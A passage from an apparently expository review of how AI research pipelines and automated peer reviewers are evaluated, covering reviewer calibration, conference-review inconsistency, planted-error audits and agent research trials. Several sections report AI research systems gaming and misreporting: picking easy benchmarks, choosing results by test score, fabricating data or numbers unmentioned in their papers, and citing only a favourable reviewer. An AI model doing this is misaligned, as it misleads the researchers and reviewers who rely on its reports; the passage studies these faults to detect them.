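Much of that agreement could occur by chance. The sample included proposals from AI Night-Scientist, GPT-4.1 and an untrained model, the last two of whose proposals SciJudge rejected almost every time in the main test. If the sample had equal numbers from each of the three, SciJudge would have chosen the reconstructed proposal about 89% of the time. If the researchers chose it 80% of the time, the two would agree on 73% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. The researchers were also predicting citations, so agreement with them doesn't show that SciJudge was right.

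### What hits and misses mean

A match with a later paper may only mean that the idea was the obvious next step. In HindSight, 42% of ideas matched a later paper even when the model was given only a topic name. HindSight also doesn't check whether an idea matches papers from before the cutoff. A proposal to ask a model the same question ten times and look for disagreement could score well because researchers keep publishing variations on that method.

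For a group choosing its next project, a match with later papers could count against an idea. If three other groups publish the idea within six months, it was timely but probably not worth starting. Matching a single target paper is stronger evidence of insight than matching any paper in a large pool, provided that the prompt didn't reveal the answer and the model had no other access to it.

Misses are harder to interpret. Nobody may have tried the idea, or someone may have tried it, failed and published nothing. The matching paper may also be missing from the pool or use different terms. Suppose a field has 100 equally good ideas and researchers publish the 30 most fashionable during the test period. A system that proposed all 100 would have a hit rate of 30%, while one that proposed only those 30 would score 100%. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity but accepts it in order to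 measure whether ideas anticipate real research trends.

Citations add a further bias, because they depend on how many people work on a topic and how well known the authors are, as well as on the quality of the idea. Matching SciJudge's training pairs by field and date removes only part of this bias, since a broad field contains topics that many people work on and topics that few do. In one case, SciJudge correctly favored a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because of the topic's lasting relevance and "citation momentum". Those are sensible reasons to predict more citations, but weak evidence of the idea's quality.

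Qiu and colleagues also use citations to measure novelty. Their score multiplies an idea's relation to earlier and later papers by the citation count of the later ones, so the same idea would look more novel in a popular field. A paper's citations also depend on its experiments, its writing and any software released with it. IP-Adapter has 1,397 citations, but the short proposal that matched it included none of that work.

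## Automated reviewers and peer review of complete papers

Conferences and journals judge finished research by sending each paper to reviewers. Pipeline developers submit machine-written papers to these human reviewers, and they also build automated reviewers that imitate human ones and can score far more papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues did both in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026.

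### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

The AI Scientist does machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. It builds a list of ideas, rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards any too close to papers it finds in a literature search. It then writes code and runs experiments. In the more autonomous of its two versions, it explores variants of a program as branches of a tree, tries to repair the ones that crash, and continues from the most promising one. Finally, it writes the paper section by section in a conference template and searches for papers to cite.

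The Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It reads the paper's text, scores its soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It does this five times with the same prompt. In a further call, the model acts as the area chair, the person who weighs a paper's reviews, and merges the five reviews into a meta-review with a final verdict. The reviewer doesn't search the literature and has no access to the code or experiment logs.

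Two of the paper's main findings rest on this reviewer's scores: The AI Scientist writes better papers with newer models and with more computing time. A reviewer biased toward the prose of newer models, or of its own model family, could produce the first trend. In the graph of the second, each point averages 30 scores, from five reviews of each of six papers. The error bars are calculated as if all 30 scores were independent, but reviews of the same paper aren't. If the five reviews of each paper always agreed, the error bars would need to be √5 (about 2.2) times as long.

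### The comparison with human reviewers

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer against past ICLR decisions, using 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025, which postdates the model's training data. For a human baseline, they used a NeurIPS 2021 experiment in which two independent committees judged the same papers. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and scored the other committee's against them.

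They conclude that the reviewer performs about as well as people. On the 2025 papers, it had an F1 score of 0.67 for acceptances, compared with 0.49 for the human committee. But the two figures come from samples with different shares of accepted papers, and F1 depends heavily on that share.

About 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample were accepted ones, although ICLR accepted only 32% of its submissions that year. In the NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, the answer-key committee accepted 206 of 764 papers, or 27%. We can apply the reviewer's error rates to that mix. It wrongly rejects 17% of accepted papers and wrongly accepts 52% of rejected ones, so it would

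- accept 171 of the 206 accepted papers and reject 35
- accept 290 of the 558 rejected papers and reject 268

It would accept 461 papers in all, and the F1 formula from earlier gives

F1 = 2 × 171 / (461 + 206) = 0.51

Accuracy is (171 + 268)/764, or 0.57. The second human committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers and 96 of the 558, so its F1 is 198/(195 + 206), or 0.49, and its accuracy is 561/764, or 0.73.

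| Measure | Automated Reviewer, 44% accepted | Automated Reviewer, 27% accepted | Human committee, 27% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers it accepts | 52% | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it rejects | 17% | 17% | 52% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Most of the reviewer's lead on F1 therefore comes from the difference in samples. A reviewer that accepted every paper would have an F1 of 0.61 on the 2025 papers, above the human committee's 0.49, but only 0.43 on the NeurIPS mix. Yamada and colleagues warn that the different pools of papers could explain the higher F1.

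Accuracy is misleading in the other direction. Rejecting all 764 papers would be right 73% of the time, the same as the human committee, so the committee is more accurate than the reviewer mostly because it is more reluctant to accept papers. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the proportion of accepted and rejected papers, and Yamada and colleagues report 0.66 for both. By that measure, the reviewer separates accepted from rejected papers about as well as a second committee does, as they claim, but it is much more lenient.

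That leniency is a problem for a pipeline that produces many weak papers. Suppose a conference would accept 50 of a pipeline's 1,000 papers. If the error rates stayed the same, the automated reviewer would pass about 42 of those 50 and 494 of the other 950, so only 8% of the papers it passed would be among the 50. A human committee would pass about 24 of the 50 and 163 of the other 950, which raises the share to 13%. Neither would filter the papers well on its own, but the automated reviewer would leave people with nearly three times as many to read.

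The samples also differ because the two conferences attract different submissions, and because the accepted ICLR papers were final versions while the rejected ones were original submissions. Authors usually improve a paper before its final version, so some of the reviewer's apparent accuracy may come from recognizing polished papers.

### Moving the pass mark

Yamada and colleagues also tried other prompts and models, with one review per paper. Most of the rates below are uncertain by 6 to 11 percentage points.

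| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 45% | 15% |
| o4-mini, told to accept when unsure | 88% | 0% |
| o4-mini, told to reject when unsure | 18% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% |

o4-mini accepted 45% of the papers that people had rejected. Adding one instruction changed that share to 18% or 88%, depending on the instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly all the papers that people had accepted and most of those they had rejected, while GPT-4o rejected almost everything. An "accept" verdict is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows how often that reviewer accepts papers.

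The strongest evidence for the reviewer comes from the stricter o4-mini prompt. With this prompt, the reviewer wrongly accepted about as many papers as the human committee (18% against 17%) and wrongly rejected fewer (41% against 52%). This suggests that a different pass mark could correct much of the leniency. However, the test papers were probably from the older set, which the model may have seen in training. Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement overall and kept the standard prompt.

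Other models are lenient too. In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) had nine open-weight models review papers with public human reviews. When given the full text, the models gave average scores of 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10, while most human scores were between 3 and 7. The models' scores differed from the human scores by 4.5 to 6.2 points on average for papers that people rated 3 or lower, but by only 0.6 to 1.0 for papers rated 7 or higher.

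Akella and colleagues take this to mean that the models review strong papers well. But a program that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern, because an 8 is about right for a strong paper and far too high for a weak one. When five of the models saw only titles, keywords and abstracts, no model's scores had a correlation above about 0.15 with the human scores. The models were small compared with the leading ones of 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

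### Three papers at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues also submitted machine-written papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with permission from the organizers and an ethics board. The workshop, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomes negative results. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference and have lower standards for acceptance. This one accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

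The researchers submitted three of the 43 papers that the workshop reviewed. The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The organizers said that they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the researchers had decided in advance to withdraw all three.

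The AI Scientist generated 161 ideas for the workshop, and its developers picked three of them for these papers. The system then made 30 attempts at the experiments and wrote 37 drafts, and the developers chose one draft per idea. They checked that each idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and matched the idea, and that the draft had no broken citations or missing figures, but nobody edited the text.

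Yamada and colleagues point out that The AI Scientist would have written the same three papers without this selection, only among many others. This supports the claim that the system can write a paper that passes review, but it doesn't show how often it would. The success rate of one in three applies only to the hand-picked papers, and nobody knows how the other 34 drafts would have done. Three typical submissions to this workshop would have produced 2.1 acceptances on average, so even the selected papers did no better than usual, although three are too few to show that they did worse.

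The accepted paper also had a flaw that its reviewers couldn't see. The paper tested whether a penalty added during training helps a neural network learn to combine simple arithmetic operations, and reported that it doesn't. When the researchers inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the results less reliable. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty acted on. One reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, wrote in their summary that the penalty acted on the hidden state, but the code applied it to the inputs' representations.

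The researchers judged that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. The Automated Reviewer, using its normal prompt, had rated all three below the conference standard. After the researchers adjusted its prompt for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers favored. A reviewer that passed one of the three at random would have picked that paper a third of the time.

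### How much chance there is in an acceptance

NeurIPS has twice measured how far its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organizers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted only 22 of those.

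The 2021 experiment, which supplied the human baseline above, was larger, with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that both committees accepted 99 papers and both rejected 462. They disagreed on 203, and the remaining 118 were withdrawn by their authors after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if each had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected about half (50.6%).

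The two committees agreed even less when they were more selective. Of the 51 papers that one or the other chose for talks or "spotlights", both chose only three. For 24 papers, every reviewer on one committee favored acceptance and every reviewer on the other favored rejection.

For a single machine-written paper, acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality, and it becomes weaker if other attempts go unreported. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that a rejected paper would have had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. If a laboratory submits n papers and each has a probability p of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is

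1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper independently has a 14.9% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 38% for three papers and 80% for ten. A laboratory could therefore submit ten papers of the quality that NeurIPS usually rejects, announce the one that got in, and not mention the rest. Weak papers probably have an even better chance at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions.

Yamada and colleagues reported all three of their results and submitted to no other venue, so their test doesn't have this problem. But several companies have run similar tests, and readers will hear more about the successes. A better measure would be the acceptance rate over a large number of blind submissions that the developers announce in advance. With 100 papers and a true acceptance rate of 70%, the standard error would be about 4.6 percentage points.

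Much of the inconsistency comes from differences of opinion among reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's opinion of this paper

The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After adjusting for leniency, half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores was specific to that reviewer.

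Averaging reviewers' scores should reduce the effect of individual opinions. If three reviewers' opinions were independent, the average scores of two committees would correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55. Discussion may be one reason for the lower correlation, because a persuasive reviewer can sway the rest of a committee.

Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (correlation of 0.05). Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and citations are a biased measure. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers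 but bad at identifying good ones.

The disagreement between committees also limits how high an automated reviewer can score on past decisions. That limit is higher than the agreement between two committees, because a second committee adds random errors of its own. In 2021 the two committees' final scores correlated at 0.586, so a reviewer that perfectly measured whatever the committees agree on would correlate with either of them at √0.586, or about 0.77.

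### Errors planted in real papers

Conference decisions are a poor standard for judging automated reviewers, so some researchers plant errors in papers and count how many a reviewer finds. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* with 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the reviewers' training data.

The researchers made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind, and each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A model proposed the changes and a program checked them. In one abstract, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140. Another altered paper described a calculation as about 200 times faster but gave the times as 13 hours before and 6 minutes after, when a 200-fold speedup would have cut it to about 4 minutes. The two sets contained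 357 planted errors.

Some models reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence prompt asking for a journal referee's report and once with 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, could also run programs and download papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has separate modules that must check equations, numbers and cited sources.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
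|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
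| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not tested |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

With the same short prompt, the best model found about five times as many errors as the worst. The long prompt more than doubled Claude Code's detection rate, partly because the agent wrote and ran programs to check numbers, which it never did with the short prompt. Skepthical led in astrophysics, but GPT-5.5 with a more concise version of the long prompt found 68.9% of the errors there, and the gap between them could be chance.

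Citation errors were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of them, and no other reviewer found more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. The reviewers did better on machine-learning citations, apparently because the models' training had covered that literature.

Reviewers did not always find serious errors more often than minor ones. On the machine-learning papers, the more capable reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors, which were typos and similar slips. They found only 45% of the clear ones, which included methods that contradicted the results and claims about checks that nobody had run. A reviewer can therefore find many errors and still miss the more important ones.

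A reviewer could also find many errors by objecting to everything, so Zubeldia and colleagues ran each reviewer on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The models that judged the objections often disagreed, and ambiguous objections didn't count as false, so the true rates may be higher.

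Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decided by majority whether a review had identified a planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether judges gave more credit to reviews by models from their own family. For each of eight single-family reviewers, they took the detection rate according to the same-family judge and subtracted the average rate according to the other two. Favoritism would make the difference positive. On average it was −1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and −0.2 in machine learning, and the uncertainty range never went above 0.7.

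This is good evidence that family preference didn't inflate the detection rates. But each judge had a description of the error and only had to check whether the review mentioned it, so preference had little chance to affect the judgment. The test doesn't show whether an AI reviewer would fairly score a paper written by a model from its own family.

For one paper, a human annotator who didn't know the judges' verdicts checked 132 of them and agreed with 127. In the other five, the judges had credited a detection that the annotator rejected, so the published rates may be slightly too high. The study tested no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would find fewer than 81% of such errors. Planted errors may be easier to find than an author's own mistakes. The study also left out novelty, significance and missing experiments.

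### Reviews that beat the experts'

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026). King and Worthington used rapidPeer, a service that reviews drafts by university faculty before they are submitted to a journal. It pays its reviewers well, chooses them carefully and asks them to read the whole paper. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

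The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the guidelines given to the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web searches. GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews on topics relevant to each paper, such as its figures or statistics. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the review pairs without knowing which reviews were human.

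King and Worthington report that the AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion by wide margins. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate. The researchers had expected a more mixed result. To test whether the model judge preferred machine writing, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. This test and the editors' judgments make it unlikely that such a preference explains the whole result.

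Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two of them. In a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

CMU Paper Reviewer, a Carnegie Mellon University project, had scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature*-family journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. In comparisons of whole reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat that reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is still a strong result, because a typical reviewer would have been a lower standard.

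### A useful review and a valid score

These studies show that AI can write reviews that help authors, but they don't show that the same model's scores are valid, because helping an author and scoring a paper are different tasks. RapidPeer's reviewers are instructed to be comprehensive and helpful to an author who is revising, and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington therefore compared advice, and they didn't measure whether it led to better papers.

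Suppose a pipeline writes a paper on our three-language warning, and a reviewer makes ten comments. Two identify a missing baseline and a wrong number in a table, and the other eight are trivial or mistaken. The review is still useful, because an author can check all ten comments in an afternoon, fix the two real problems and ignore the rest. The same reviewer's overall score of 6 contains no specific claim to check. If a pipeline uses that score to decide which papers to keep, an error in the score directly affects the decision.

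An automated reviewer that predicts human reviewers' scores well may not be good at finding errors, and vice versa. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 human conference reviews but found fewer than 2% of the planted errors. It may still predict scores reasonably well, which the audit didn't test. A reviewer could also list every flaw in a paper and still misjudge how much they matter.

*Just Ask the Model* provides some direct evidence in favor of AI scores. It compared model and expert ratings of 60 working papers in economics and social science. GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as the experts' rankings agreed with each other. The study proposes using such models as raters alongside people. But agreement on the ranking doesn't establish where the pass mark should be, and the Automated Reviewer's main weakness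 was its pass mark. Authors can also deliberately mislead AI reviewers, which is another reason not to rely on AI scores alone.

A developer can calibrate the reviewer by running it on papers with known decisions and raising the pass mark until it accepts the same share as the conference. This corrects leniency toward human papers, but the same pass mark may be wrong for machine-written ones. In *LLM-REVal*, described earlier, simulated reviewers scored machine papers higher than human papers on the same topics, and readers often disagreed with the simulated reviewers. Developers would need human decisions on many machine papers to set a pass mark for them, and the workshop test provided decisions on only three.

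## Grading by the question's own researchers, and by checking code and logs

The reviewers who favored The AI Scientist's workshop paper couldn't see that its test data overlapped with its training data. Conference reviewers usually have only the finished paper and a few hours to review it. Some evaluators therefore use graders who have spent months on the same question, and others inspect the code and records behind a paper.

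### An agent takes on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the authors' findings or remember them from training. It can also answer in its own way, whereas benchmarks built on a target paper reward only ideas that match that paper.

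They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a model's persona can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, using something only this kind of model offers.

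Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credits, time on rented processors and full access to the web. It ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The researchers intervened three times: they patched a bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors then gave these scores:

| Criterion | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
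|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found its experiments hard to understand and its choices of traits and data poorly motivated. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, saw them fail and concluded that no such signal could work.

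The agents did run hundreds of experiments and fix nearly every technical problem on their own, although nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Africa was also interested in one finding, that training a model to imitate the style of misaligned answers didn't make it behave badly more generally.

### How the agents spent six days

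Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, so they tested ideas on small datasets they had written or picked by hand. When an idea failed, they seldom found a creative way around the problem. They corrected details but never started over, even with days left. They also managed resources badly and lost track of instructions as the work went on.

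The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It used just over a third of its model credits, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

To check whether OpenClaw was the problem, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent found a real dataset to test its alarm on, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It also misjudged its budget in the opposite direction, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

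The repeat matters because the OpenClaw bug had forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work each time. That could explain some of the forgotten instructions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the bug made little difference because the run with more restarts failed in the same way as the other. The Codex run is better evidence for this, since it had similar problems without OpenClaw, but it covered only one question, and Kirgis and colleagues report no author scores for it.

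### Good criticism that didn't improve the papers

A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts, seeing only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also use three outside AI reviewers. Many criticisms in the final self-reviews matched those the human authors made later.

| Human author's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|
| The five main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
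| Scoring a trait by counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic and not the trait |
| A few failed signals don't show that none would work | Six failed statistics don't show that the model's internals offer no advantage |
| The alarm adds little to earlier methods | The method is off the shelf, and the results mostly confirm what people expected |

The self-reviews never recommended acceptance. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other reviewers were much more negative.

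The agents mostly responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If a reviewer objected that the traits were hand-picked, for example, an agent could admit this in the paper without choosing better ones. Admitting it makes the paper more honest but doesn't strengthen the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues think this happened partly because the reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

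A sound critique therefore doesn't ensure better work. Improving the work also requires identifying the most important criticism and thinking of a better experiment, and a pipeline can fail at either step even with an excellent automated reviewer.

But this study can't show that the AI reviewers were excellent. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Running the same AI reviewers on the human authors' original papers would help show whether these reviewers can recognize good work.

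### Two papers, and graders with a stake

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The low scores make the evidence somewhat stronger, because neither paper came close to acceptance. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put this in a real review. A blind reviewer couldn't have made that criticism. The graders are also coauthors of the study, and its lead researchers disclose that some of the graders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed.

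Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms without having seen the original papers. Nguyen agreed, from his own experience, that the signals the agent tested don't work, but he objected to the general conclusion the agent drew from them. Bias could still have lowered the scores by a point or so. Experts grading blind could check this for the agent's persona paper, which the researchers have released, but not yet for its TabPFN paper.

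The study also did not test how other researchers would do with the same question and six days. The original authors spent months on their papers. The scores show that the agents fell short of a leading conference's standard, but not that they did worse than people would have in the same time.

### What a finished paper can hide

Expert graders can spot weak reasoning, but some faults can't be seen in a paper's text. Suppose our example pipeline tries 20 versions of the three-language warning on the same 600 wrong answers. Every version has a true catch rate of 58%, the same as the baseline, but each measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points too high on average, or nearly 62%. The pipeline's paper reports only that version, with a plausible gain of about four points, and the other 19 attempts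 appear only in the logs.

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found simpler faults in an early hands-on test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran the first version of The AI Scientist on GPT-4o to look for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems. They supplied working code and two ideas, and the system added ten more ideas. It labeled all 12 as novel, although several were well known. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors.

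The other seven produced papers, at a total cost of $42, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system planned to compare two, three, four and five splits of the data, but its code always used two. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed the most serious faults. Its verdicts mean little, because it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, half of which human reviewers had accepted. In the later tests of the Automated Reviewer, GPT-4o also rejected almost everything. These results come from a version of the system that its developers have since rebuilt, but a proposal by Beel and colleagues still applies. Since a pipeline can record every prompt, code change and abandoned run, they want its developers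 to publish those records.

Automated reviewers can also accept papers with such faults. In MLReplicate, a 2026 study cited in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), experts reviewed ten agent-written papers that an automated review pipeline had accepted. In 59% of their reviews, the experts flagged fabricated or unsupported claims.

### Four faults in two research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the more autonomous version of The AI Scientist for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, choosing flattering metrics, and choosing results after seeing the test scores. To rule out memorized answers, they invented a task in which a model has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of colored shapes.

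For the benchmark test, they offered 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty and asked each system to pick four. Without earlier scores, The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly across the levels, and 18% of its picks came from the easiest one. When they showed it the best earlier score on each dataset, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

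To detect leaks, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that didn't peek at them could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data. But The AI Scientist reported accuracy of 97% or higher in four of its 20 runs, because it had made up its own data or used only part of the data supplied. Agent Laboratory did this in two of its 20 runs, and its papers mentioned neither case. The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too.

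The researchers found no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look better, but the choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the metrics. When one of two equally suitable metrics came first, Agent Laboratory used only that one in all 20 runs. It usually reported both when the other came first.

The clearest fault was choosing results by their test scores. Each system compares its own experiments and decides which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave the systems sets of five experiments. In each set, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else.

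| System and experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist: worst in training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Researchers are supposed to choose a method before seeing its test score, to avoid the kind of inflation in the three-language example. Both systems used test scores when choosing a method, and The AI Scientist relied on them heavily.

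### The paper alone, or the paper with logs and code

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an automated auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They told the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fault to look for and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
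|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than guessing. Part of the improvement from adding code and logs may come from the study's design. Leaked data and flattering metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted them. They describe planting leaks by changing the code and the logs but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, the auditor couldn't have found the leaks from it alone. The gains on the other two faults, 15.0 and 16.5 percentage points, are therefore probably a better guide to how much code and logs help than the 34.5 points for leaks. The study didn't test logs without code, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

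Even with access to all the material, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. Suppose a conference audits 1,000 projects and 100 have a particular fault. The auditor would catch about 78 of the faulty projects but also flag 270 clean ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. With papers alone, about 11% would be correct, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking projects at random. An auditor like this can help people decide which projects to check first, but it shouldn't reject any on its own.

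### Numbers that reproduce from the wrong code

Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce its numbers even when the code doesn't do what the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited projects from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published methods. Of 188 projects, 92 lacked something an auditor needs, usually a dataset or a trained model. The researchers checked the other 96 by hand, with AI models suggesting possible problems.

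The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 of the 96 projects, but in eight of those the code didn't match the paper's claims. Across all 96 projects, 28 had at least one such mismatch. The most common was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description (ten projects), followed by leaked data or labels (seven).

A failed rerun doesn't prove that a result is false. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24 and the rerun gave 30.66, but nobody could run the full method because the file that should have held the trained model was a web page.

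Shen and colleagues also built an automated auditor, ReAgent, which compares a project's claims with its code and then reruns the experiments. By comparing claims with code, it correctly judged whether a project had a mismatch 78% of the time. Calling every project clean would be right 71% of the time but would find none of the 28 faulty projects. ReAgent found 23 of them and wrongly flagged 16 clean projects. An adapted version of Luo and colleagues' auditor found all 28, but it flagged 94 of the 96 projects. Luo and colleagues built the original to find a different set of faults, so this isn't a fair test of it.

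All 96 projects came from one system, and the audit covered only those complete enough to check. The share with mismatches could be quite different elsewhere.

### Reading and running code in 936 studies

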